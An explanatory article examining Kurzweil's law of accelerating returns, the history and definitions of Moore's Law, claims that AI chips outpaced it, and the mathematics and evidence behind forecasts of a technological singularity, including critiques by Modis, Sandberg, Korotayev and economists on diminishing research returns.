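# Accelerating Returns in Technology and the Claim That AI Chips Outpaced Moore's Law

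## What do "accelerating returns" and "faster than Moore's Law" mean?

The law of accelerating returns is the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology improves at an ever faster rate because each generation of tools helps people build the next. A separate claim is that the chips that run AI systems have improved faster than Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern chip holds billions of them.

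AI forecasters link the two claims because AI needs a lot of computing, so a forecast of when machines will match people tends to include a guess about how fast computing will get cheaper. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the capacity of a human brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, based on a hundred billion neurons with a thousand connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. If his brain estimate were ten times too low, the date would slip by only 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three years if computing per dollar doubles every year and nearly seven if it doubles every two years. Kurzweil granted that such hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, since the software matters too. His best-known dates still depend on the trend.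 According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence, the "Singularity", by 2045.

### Four shapes of growth

"Exponential" has a narrower meaning than "fast", although people often use it as a synonym. Three other kinds of growth resemble exponential growth for a while. In the examples below, x is the size of some quantity after t years and e is a constant, about 2.718. All four quantities start at 1 and grow by about 40% in the first year.

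Exponential growth, such as x = e^(t/3), has a constant percentage rate. It forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. An example is x = e^(10(e^(t/30) − 1)), with t in years, where the growth rate rises by 3.4% a year. The graph of x bends upward on a logarithmic scale, but x stays finite at every date.

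In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. An example is x = (30/(30 − t))^10, where t is in years. By the time x has grown from 1 to 1,024, its growth rate has doubled. As t approaches 30, the denominator approaches zero and x grows without limit.

Logistic growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling. In the example x = 1000/(1 + 999e^(−t/3)), the ceiling is 1,000. The growth rate falls as x approaches it.

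| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 28 | 52 | 58 | 27 |
| 20 | 786 | 13,060 | 59,049 | 440 |
| 29 | 15,783 | 11.9 million | 590 trillion | 940 |
| 30 | 22,026 | 29 million | infinite | 957 |

After four years the largest value exceeds the smallest by about 10%, a difference that modest measurement error would hide. The exponential and logistic quantities still differ by less than 3% after ten years, although the logistic one will level off at 1,000 and the exponential one will pass 20,000. A forecaster can therefore learn little from a good fit to the early years about which curve the quantity is following.

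Kurzweil claims that computing power grows as a double exponential. He fitted a formula to twentieth-century machines in which the base-10 logarithm of calculations per second per $1,000 is 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. The formula's slope gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000. The word "singularity" comes from a different curve, the hyperbola, and Kurzweil explains it as what happens when a constant is divided by a number approaching zero. He adds that in his own account growth rates stay finite and only look infinite to the people living through them. He also holds that each paradigm, meaning one method of doing a job, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and flattens, and a new paradigm then takes over. He accepts that the matter and energy available for computing will eventually limit the whole series, but puts that limit beyond this century.

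### Doubling times

If a quantity doubles every D years, it multiplies by 2^(1/D) each year and by 2^(10/D) each decade.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |
| 26 months | 38% | 25-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 10-fold |
| 10 years | 7% | 2-fold |

Small differences in doubling time, in the left-hand column, produce large differences in growth, on the right. Something that doubles every eighteen months grows about three times as much over a decade as something that doubles every two years, and about ten times as much over two decades.

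The conversion also works in reverse, which gives a quick way to check published claims. A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, so dividing the years it took by ten gives the doubling time. The 2020 report *AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that a chip a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose processor is equivalent to 26 years of improvement driven by Moore's Law. That implies a doubling time of 2.6 years. CSET's own doubling time for transistor counts is two years, which would produce a thousandfold gain in 20 years. Both figures can be right because the first is for processor performance and the second is for the number of transistors.

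Percentages need the same care, because a growth rate can be compounded yearly or continuously. In *Establishing Moore's Law*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2006) reported that the density of memory chips introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s grew 31% a year, or doubled about every 26 months. At 31% compounded yearly, doubling would take 31 months. The figures nearly agree if the 31% is compounded continuously, which comes to about 36% over a full year and a doubling every 27 months.

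Kurzweil also adds up doublings. He holds that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end gives 20,460 years, while a smoothly rising rate gives about 14,800. A larger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress, so the argument has to rest on things people can count, such as the price of computing.

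### What Moore wrote

Moore's Law began as an argument about cost. Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He reasoned that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them, until defects spoil so many of the larger circuits that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, some number of components per circuit makes each component cheapest. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore saw no reason why the rate should not hold for at least ten more years, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975. Mollick points out that the graph behind this projection had five points.

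The prediction came close. *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) broke down the growth since 1959 by cause. Annual doubling had multiplied the number of components about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", largely the removal of wasted space between components. A new kind of memory chip had almost no wasted space left, so he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

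A 65,000-fold increase is 16 doublings, and between six and seven of them had come from cleverness. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled that he rounded this share up to half. Without that half, each doubling would take two years instead of one. He also recalled that he had expected the slowdown after five years, but it came at once because the new memory chips proved too sensitive to radiation.

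Neither of Moore's papers gives the figure of 18 months. "I never said 18 months," he told Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore*, a *Scientific American* interview of September 1997. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* traces the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who reasoned that performance would double every 18 months because chips were gaining both more transistors and faster ones. This is plausible, since 41% more transistors a year, each about 12% faster, would raise performance by 59% a year, which doubles it every 18 months. People still credited Moore with the figure. *Keynote Transcript* (Moore, 1997) shows the host of an Intel conference in September 1997 introducing him with a joke that he settled on 18 months after catching 18 fish on a fishing trip. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) also wrongly gives 18 months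 as Moore's prediction for the number of transistors. The mistake is partly understandable, since Moore himself said in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended* that transistor counts did double every 18 months for a while.

Mollick goes further and argues that Moore's Law is a number of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. By the early 1980s people applied the name to the density of memory chips, and later to the speed of processors as well. Because the definition changed with the industry, the law looked more accurate than any single version had been. Moore himself remarked that the name had come to cover nearly any exponential change in technology. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, with minimal rise in cost, which is close to the 1975 version. AI chips are usually compared with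 that rate, which is 41% a year or 32-fold a decade. Moore's 1965 rate was far steeper, about a thousandfold a decade. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that the performance of the company's chips on AI tasks now improves at that rate.

### Transistors, density, speed and price

Much of the disagreement over whether a chip has beaten Moore's Law comes from mixing up four quantities.

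Moore's Law describes the number of transistors per chip. Transistor density is that number divided by the chip's area, so it grows more slowly than the number of transistors when chips get bigger. In Moore's figures for 1959 to 1975, the number of components per chip rose about 65,000-fold, but density rose only about 3,200-fold because chip area grew 20-fold.

Speed is the number of calculations a chip performs each second. It depends partly on transistors, because smaller ones switch faster and a larger number can do more work at once, and partly on the chip's design. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which ran 20 million instructions a second in 1989, 27 million in a 1990 version and 41 million in a 1991 version. Its speed doubled in two years with no change in the number of transistors.

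Kurzweil prefers speed per dollar, or price-performance, to transistor counts because it reflects every kind of ingenuity, including better circuit layouts and ways of doing many calculations in parallel. But it also reflects market gluts and shortages. Moore told Gibbs that the price of memory chips had fallen by 80% in the previous year, so a dollar bought five times as much memory. Manufacturers had cut prices because they had more capacity than demand, not because they were making five times as many chips. Such a price drop can reverse when demand returns, unlike an advance in manufacturing.

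"Faster than Moore's Law" therefore usually compares speed, or speed per dollar, with a benchmark for the number of transistors. This comparison is legitimate if readers remember that chips can outpace the benchmark even when transistors keep shrinking at the same rate.

### GPUs, AI chips and FLOP/s

A computer's main processor is its central processing unit, or CPU, which handles general tasks and does much of its work one step after another. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has many arithmetic units that work side by side. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires repeating the same calculation for every point on a screen. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, also need enormous numbers of identical calculations that do not depend on one another, so GPUs suit them.

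CSET defines AI chips as chips that gain speed and efficiency on AI calculations by giving up performance on other work. The definition includes GPUs; field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits a customer can rearrange after purchase; and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for a single use.

The usual measure of their speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. The computer stores a floating-point number in a form of scientific notation, as digits and an exponent, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Sun and colleagues compiled data on more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs and found that the fastest GPUs of 2019 reached about 16 trillion FLOP/s, roughly ten times the speed of a typical CPU. These figures are theoretical peaks that assume every arithmetic unit is always busy, which almost never happens in real programs.

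A FLOP/s figure also means little without the number format, which is how many bits represent each number. FP32, or single precision, uses 32 bits and so has about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns. FP16 has 65,536, and FP4 has 16. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs fewer transistors, so the same area of silicon can do more of it each second, and neural networks often still work with the coarser rounding. On the GPUs that Sun and colleagues studied, single-precision units outnumbered those for FP64, the 64-bit double-precision format, by about 2 to 1 in models for scientific computing and by about 32 to 1 in models for games. A GPU rated at 16 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 would reach about 8 trillion in FP64 with the scientific ratio and half a trillion with the gaming one.

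Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a manufacturer releases a chip that is no faster than its predecessor in FP32 but can also do FP16 arithmetic at twice that speed. The advertised peak speed doubles. A neural network that works well in FP16 may run up to twice as fast, but a physics simulation that needs FP32 runs no faster.

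## How is progress supposed to speed itself up?

The law of accelerating returns rests on a feedback loop in which people use the products of one stage of technology to make the next. Kurzweil traces the loop back to biology. DNA gave living things a way to record what had worked, so evolution could build on earlier results. Once animals had basic body plans, organs such as the brain could evolve more quickly. Technology continues the process by faster means. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives computers as an example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next design.

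As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it. Kurzweil concludes that this increases the rate of exponential growth itself.

Both loops could stall when a method reaches its limits. Kurzweil argues that they keep going because investors start funding the next paradigm while the old one is still maturing. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until, around 1960, they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

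Kurzweil considers the two resources behind accelerating progress "relatively unbounded". One is the variety of the environment, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. The other is the "order" the process has already built up, which he defines as information that fits a purpose. Nobody has a unit for order in this sense, so the argument in words cannot show how fast progress should accelerate, or even that it should. Kurzweil offers a model to show both.

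### The model and its algebra

The model's two main quantities are computing power per dollar, V, and knowledge of how to build computers, W. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = bV. Here a and b are constants, and dW/dt is the amount of knowledge people add per year.

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows by a constant percentage, so W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the knowledge people start with. Computing power grows at the same rate. If ab is 0.35 a year, both double every two years indefinitely. Kurzweil calls this ordinary exponential growth a "regular Moore's Law".

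To get acceleration he adds N, the amount that people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially: N = N₀e^(nt). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times power, so dW/dt = bNV = abNW. Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is abN. When spending doubles, the growth rate doubles. The full solution, with exp(x) standing for e^x, is

W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/n)(e^(nt) − 1)].

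This is a true double exponential, but Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives a different result. Its formula contains the term (C3^(C6 t))^(C7 t), which simplifies to C3^(C6 × C7 × t²). With t² in the exponent, the growth rate rises in proportion to t. It doubles between year 10 and year 20 and then takes twenty years to double again, whereas an exponentially growing rate would double at equal intervals. The printed formula would be right if spending started at zero and rose by the same number of dollars each year.

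*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) repeated the mistake and described exp(Ct²) as a double exponential. Kurzweil had already corrected it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The solution there has e^(c4 t) in the exponent and differs from the one above only by a constant factor.

The table shows how much the spending assumption matters. In both cases computing power starts at 1 and doubles every two years at first.

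| Year | Power if spending is constant | Power if spending doubles every decade | Doubling time if spending doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 years |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | 1 year |
| 20 | 1,024 | 3.3 million | 6 months |
| 30 | 32,768 | 1.6 quadrillion | 3 months |

In Kurzweil's model, using better tools to build better tools produces exponential growth at a constant rate. The growth rate rises only because he assumes that spending, N, rises too.

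His own figures make this assumption hard to defend. The growth rate in the formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers rises 3.4-fold in a hundred years. If the growth rate is proportional to spending, spending also rose only 3.4-fold. The 2005 appendix puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year, which would imply nearly $300 billion a year in 1905, when computing meant mechanical calculators and punched-card tabulators. Actual spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold. The most likely explanation is that a given amount of spending buys a smaller percentage improvement as knowledge accumulates, which the model does not allow for.

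### Why not infinite growth?

Sandberg raises a different problem with N. Kurzweil argues in words that people spend more on computing because it improves, but in his equations spending follows a fixed path regardless of knowledge. If spending is instead proportional to knowledge, N = cW, then dW/dt = abcW², and growth is hyperbolic, meaning that W becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's verbal argument, taken literally, therefore leads to a more extreme conclusion than his equations do.

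The general equation is dW/dt = gW^φ, where W is knowledge and g is a constant. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, even slightly, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil rejects this last case in the 2005 appendix because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks a double exponential matches the data. Sandberg agrees that nothing real becomes infinite but does not think this rules out the equations. A hyperbola may describe growth well until some neglected limit takes effect, just as theories of gravity remain useful even though they contain infinities.

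The link between knowledge and computing power matters just as much. Kurzweil calls V = aW a conservative assumption because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. For example, a faster circuit and a better processor design each improve a computer by some factor. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, instead sets V = e^W, so that each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace without help from computers, W = t and V = e^t, which is a regular Moore's Law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their power, then V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0. If both contribute, computing power appears to grow exponentially for a while and then also becomes infinite.

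Moravec's equations weaken the case for the feedback loop in one respect. One would expect computing power to double steadily if better computers helped to design their successors, but also if they gave no help and people kept finding improvements at a constant pace, so Moore's Law alone is not enough to show which is happening.

The 2005 appendix also derives double exponential growth without rising spending. Kurzweil reasons that a network with n users is worth about log(n) to each of them, so its total value is proportional to n × log(n). He applies the same pattern to knowledge and writes dW/dt = W + W ln W. The appendix makes another small error by giving the solution as exp(e^t), which solves dW/dt = W ln W. Sandberg gives the correct solution, exp(e^t − 1), which is still a double exponential.

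It is also fragile. If the logarithm is squared, the solution becomes exp(tan t), which is infinite when t reaches about 1.57. Kurzweil therefore needs the logarithm's exponent to be at most 1. He supports this with an estimate of what the internet is worth to its users, which is different from how fast existing knowledge helps people discover more.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil bases his figure of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century on the simpler premise that the rate of progress doubles every decade, not on this model. From the same premise, he concludes that the first hundred years' worth of progress will take only 25 years.

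If the rate starts at one "year of progress" per year and rises smoothly, the total after T years is (10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1), or about 14.4 × (2^(T/10) − 1). For a full century, this gives the smooth total of 14,800. A century of progress takes about 30 years, because the total reaches 100 when 2^(T/10) is about 7.9.

Kurzweil's figure of 25 years for a century of progress, like his 20,000, matches the shortcut of crediting each decade with its final rate. The first decade then counts for 20 years of progress and the second for 40. The remaining 40 take five years at eight times the original rate. The same shortcut makes the whole twentieth century equal to 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the figure Kurzweil gave in 2004. The smooth calculation gives 14.4, and his 2001 figure of 25 years matches neither result. Both methods give the same ratio between the centuries, with the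 twenty-first bringing 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, close to the "thousand times" that Kurzweil claims.

Small changes in the wording can alter the type of growth. *The Singularity Is Near* has another version of the claim, which *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* summarises as a doubling in 14 years, another in seven, "and so on". If each interval were half the one before, the intervals would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite around 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, each successive 20 years' worth of progress, measured at the starting rate, takes about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years. These intervals also keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite at a particular date.

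The choice of what to count matters more than the arithmetic. Computing power per dollar doubles far more often than once a decade, but its percentage growth rate doubles only about every 57 years in Kurzweil's fitted formula. If each doubling of computing power counts as an equal step of progress, the formula implies that the twenty-first century will see about 196 years of progress at the rate of 2000, roughly a hundredth of his headline figure. His claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years comes from his estimate that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade, and that estimate depends on what counts as a paradigm shift.

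### Do S-curves add up to an exponential?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth is logistic, meaning that the amount added each year depends on both the growth achieved so far and the growth still possible. One of his examples is cumulative US oil production. An exponential fits the figures from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, but after that its fit gets steadily worse.

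Modis also tries to estimate how much growth an apparently exponential trend has left. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, and he thinks most people would notice the gap. A trend that still looks exponential should therefore be below 13% of its ceiling. He adds that a process below about 10% of its ceiling cannot yet have a serious effect on society. On this reasoning, any exponential trend that already matters will level off at roughly 7 to 10 times its present size. His historical examples extend the range to 14 times.

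The 10% rule is the weak part of Modis's argument because it conflicts with Moore's Law. Modis accepts that the number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled every two years for four decades from the early 1970s. Personal computers already had a serious effect on society by 1992, so his rule would have allowed at most a fourteenfold increase from then on. The number instead grew about a thousandfold over the next twenty years.

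Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off. *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001), a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, describes the history of computing as a "cascade" of S-curves, in which the limits of each paradigm increase the pressure to find another. Kurzweil points out that transistors did not share the limits of vacuum tubes because they were a new kind of device.

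A chain of S-curves produces exponential growth only under certain conditions. If every new paradigm raises the ceiling a thousandfold and lasts twenty years, growth averages about 41% a year. If each paradigm instead adds the same absolute amount, growth is linear. For the growth rate to keep rising, later paradigms must either raise the ceiling by larger multiples or arrive sooner. The four transitions between computing's five paradigms are good evidence that one paradigm can replace another, but they are a small sample from which to infer a law.

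Kurzweil agrees that transport has levelled off and explains that communication now meets many of the needs that once required travel. This may be true, but it narrows the theory. In his January 2001 essay he applied the law of accelerating returns to "all of technology", but by July he was saying that exponential growth applies specifically to the processing and movement of information.

Modis responds that the whole cascade sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He cites the discovery of stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he adds that slow periods separate the smaller curves. He also interprets short life cycles differently from Kurzweil. He says small curves last longest near the middle of the large one, so shortening life cycles suggest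 that the technology is nearing exhaustion. If a manufacturer's model names change three times as often as they used to, he infers that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted.

That is a lot to infer from product names, which can change for marketing reasons. Elements and railway routes also have fairly clear limits, since there are only so many stable elements to find and places to connect. Computing must have a physical limit too, as Kurzweil accepts, but the curve so far cannot show how far away that limit is.

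### Rising research effort and diminishing returns

Economists have tested the model more directly by measuring whether improvement gets harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared the growth of transistor counts with the research behind it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate the semiconductor share of research at conglomerates. They then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers.

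The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If growth had been proportional to research effort, the doubling time would have fallen from two years to about six weeks. Research productivity, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18. They kept the same figure when they published the paper in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

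The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted, ranging from 8-fold to 26-fold across the industry-wide measures. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but that mostly reflects Intel's growth, since the company did only 0.4% of the total research in 1971. A systematic undercount of early research would exaggerate the decline, so Bloom and colleagues took care to include firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. Only a very large undercount would account for an 18-fold increase in research.

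Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* replies that the result is unsurprising. Chips had become some 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings, so it seems reasonable that the next doubling should take 25 times as many researchers, the figure in an early draft. This is a fair point about how mild the diminishing returns are, since on the later figures each doubling required only about 14% more researchers than the one before.

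For Kurzweil's model, however, even mild diminishing returns make a large difference. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure returns to research, uses a more general equation known as the Jones law of motion. With Kurzweil's symbols, and with research effort as N, a simple version is

growth rate of W = abN × W^(−β).

The exponent β measures how quickly improvement gets harder. Kurzweil's model is the case where β is zero. If β is positive and N is constant, growth continues but its percentage rate falls towards zero. If β is positive and N grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of W follows an S-curve and levels off at n/β. Growth may accelerate for decades before then, but it eventually becomes an ordinary exponential. With steadily growing effort, W can grow as a double exponential only if β is exactly zero.

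Moore's Law gives a rough value for β. Research effort grew 6.8% a year and transistor counts about 35% a year, with both rates compounded continuously. If 35% is the rate at which growth settles, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. In the earlier table, spending that doubled every decade multiplied computing power by 1.6 quadrillion in thirty years. With β at 0.2, the same spending multiplies it by 32,768, the same as constant spending gave without diminishing returns. If semiconductor research had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of about 3 million-fold, and each doubling would by then have taken nearly eight years.

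The comparison with Kurzweil is inexact because his N is spending on computation rather than research by chip makers, and his V is computing power per dollar rather than the number of transistors. He could also argue that diminishing returns affect a single paradigm and that a new one resets them. Bloom and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that research gets harder within each product line while people keep inventing new lines. They looked at the United States economy as a whole, where gains from new lines should also appear. Research effort there has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. This does not rule out a reset in computing, but such resets have not been large or frequent enough to keep research productivity from falling across the economy.

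Growth could still accelerate if research effort increased fast enough as technology improved. Suppose N is proportional to W^s, because better technology attracts more research or, as with AI that helps design chips, does some of the research itself. The growth rate of W is then proportional to W^(s − β), so it rises if s is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal and falls if s is smaller. With β at 0.2, growth would speed up only if each doubling of transistor counts brought more than about 14% more research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, each doubling brought about 14% more, just enough to keep the pace steady.

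## Have the gaps between major transitions been shrinking?

Lists of major events in the history of life and technology tend to get more crowded towards the present. Kurzweil uses this as his broadest evidence for accelerating returns, because it covers billions of years rather than one century of computing. The gaps between events on these lists shrink very regularly, but people dispute whether that regularity comes from history or from the way people make lists.

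### Kurzweil's Countdown chart

The best-known evidence is Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. It uses logarithmic axes, with the number of years since each event on the horizontal axis and the number of years from that event to the next on the vertical axis. The events begin with the origin of life, the first cells with a nucleus and the Cambrian explosion, when the main animal body plans appeared. They continue through mammals, primates, upright walking and spoken language to agriculture, writing, printing, the industrial revolution, the telephone and the personal computer. The first gap is two billion years, and the last, from the personal computer to the World Wide Web, is 14 years. The points lie close to a straight line.

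Kurzweil anticipates the objection that he picked events to suit his argument, so he offers a second chart that combines 15 lists of events. They include the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and timelines from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists differ in their dates and in which events they include, so the points form a thicker band, but it follows the same line.

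All 15 lists also appear in the work of Theodore Modis, the physicist who expects progress to follow an S-curve. He objected to Kurzweil's use of them, and in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2005) he accused Kurzweil and his followers of neglecting to check their data and estimate the uncertainties.

### Where Modis's dates come from

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) collects 13 lists containing 302 dates. Besides the three already mentioned, Modis's sources included a symposium at the University of California, a *Scientific American* article on the early universe and a list that the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer wrote for him. The thirteenth list was his own. He sorted the dates into time buckets that get wider further back, and chose the widths so that each bucket held one cluster. The peaks of the clusters became his 28 "canonical milestones",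 starting with the Big Bang.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the Milky Way | 10 billion | 6 billion | 60% |
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First primates | 54.6 million | 26.1 million | 48% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
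| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | | |

The table leaves out about half of the milestones. From the Milky Way onwards there are 26 gaps, and all but one are shorter than the one before. The gaps shrink more than a hundred-million-fold over 10 billion years, but, more surprisingly, each is still between 34% and 90% of the milestone's age (right-hand column), and typically about half.

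### What a straight line means on this chart

A straight line of slope one on two logarithmic axes means that one quantity is proportional to the other. Here, the gap between one event and the next is about half the time from the first event to the present. An event two billion years ago was followed by the next about a billion years later, and an event 200 years ago was followed by the next about a century later. The rate of milestones is the reciprocal of the gap, so if x is the number of years left until the line's end date, milestones arrive at a rate of about 2/x per year, which is hyperbolic growth.

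Kurzweil, however, writes that order and complexity are "growing exponentially" in the chart, and elsewhere that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. The gaps would then halve every decade, which is inconsistent with the milestones. The gap that began in 1950 lasted 45 years. If gaps had been halving every decade until then, a gap that began in 1850 would have lasted 45 × 2^10 years, or about 46,000. The actual gap between the industrial revolution and modern physics was 125 years.

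A slower exponential fits no better. From the first gap in the table to the last, the gaps halve in length about 27 times over 10 billion years. If those halvings were evenly spaced, they would come every 370 million years, and the gaps would have barely changed throughout human existence.

The chart does fit Kurzweil's other wording of the claim, in which an interval of 14 years is followed by one of seven, because intervals that keep halving trace a hyperbola.

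### Korotayev's end dates

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the hyperbola formally with the equation y = C/(t* − t)^β, where y is the number of milestones per year, t is the date and t* is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. C and β are constants, and β = 1 gives the simple hyperbola. He applied it to Modis's milestones, leaving out the Big Bang as Kurzweil had, and to a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov that runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

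| List | C | β | End date t* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. Korotayev observes that a few pages after the Countdown chart, Kurzweil printed a graph of y = 1/x to explain what a mathematical singularity is, but did not notice that the two curves have the same shape.

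These R² values are less impressive than they sound. The rates in Modis's list span eight orders of magnitude, so a formula can be off by 25% on individual gaps and still account for nearly all the variation. The same regression on his 26 gaps also gives almost the same R² for very different end dates.

| End date | R² |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 |
| 2015 | 0.9988 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2050 | 0.9988 |
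| 2100 | 0.9984 |

If the errors in the gaps are independent, the usual 95% range for the end date runs from about 2002 to the early 2070s. The data very strongly favour a hyperbola over an exponential, but they leave the hyperbola's end date highly uncertain.

Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign that acceleration must give way to slower change around then, not that anything will become infinite. He thinks the slowdown began decades ago, because world population stopped following a similar hyperbola in the early 1970s. He also does not think that gaps always shrink. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes a slowing pattern in the universe's first few billion years, which counts against Modis's hypothesis that a single law has been in effect since the Big Bang.

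### One event per threefold step

The main objection to all these charts is that people know more about recent events than distant ones. A historian can easily name ten important developments of the past century but would struggle to name ten from any one century of the Stone Age.

Suppose that someone draws up a list by picking one event for every threefold step back from today.

| Years ago | Years to next event | Gap as share of age |
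|---|---|---|
| 2,430 | 1,620 | 67% |
| 810 | 540 | 67% |
| 270 | 180 | 67% |
| 90 | 60 | 67% |
| 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 10 | | |

On the Countdown chart's axes, these gaps fall on a straight line of slope one, with an R² of exactly 1. Nothing in the table depends on how often important events really happened. If they had come steadily, one every ten years, there would have been 162 in the oldest interval and two in the newest. The chart would still look the same, because the list-maker took one event from each interval, and it would also look the same if important events had been getting rarer.

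Modis's milestones are close to this pattern. From the Milky Way to the internet, he has an average of one for every 2.3-fold step. His method also favors this pattern, because he grouped the dates into buckets that were wider further back and adjusted them until each contained one cluster. Modis says the choice was not arbitrary and became obvious when he plotted the dates on linear graphs. But 302 dates from 13 authors can be grouped in many ways, and he does not report trying the same procedure on dates with no acceleration.

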